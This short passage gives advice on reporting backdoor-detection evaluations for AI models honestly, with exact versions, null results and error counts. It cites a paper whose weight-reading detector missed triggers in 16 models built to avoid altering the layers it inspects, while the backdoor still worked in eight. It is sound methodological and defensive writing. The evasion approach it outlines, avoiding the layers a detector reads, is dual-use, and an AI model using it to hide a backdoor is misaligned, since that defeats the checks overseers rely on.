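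A fair report names the exact model version, the settings and every test, including those that found nothing. It lists the prompts, languages and behaviours tested, and gives error rates as counts, such as 0 of 13, so that readers can judge the uncertainty. It also describes the planted flaws used to measure each detection rate, including whether their designer was trying to evade the test. For example, the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* succeeded on every ordinary backdoor but found no trigger token in 16 models whose designer had avoided changing the layers it reads in the usual way. The backdoor still worked every time in eight of those models.
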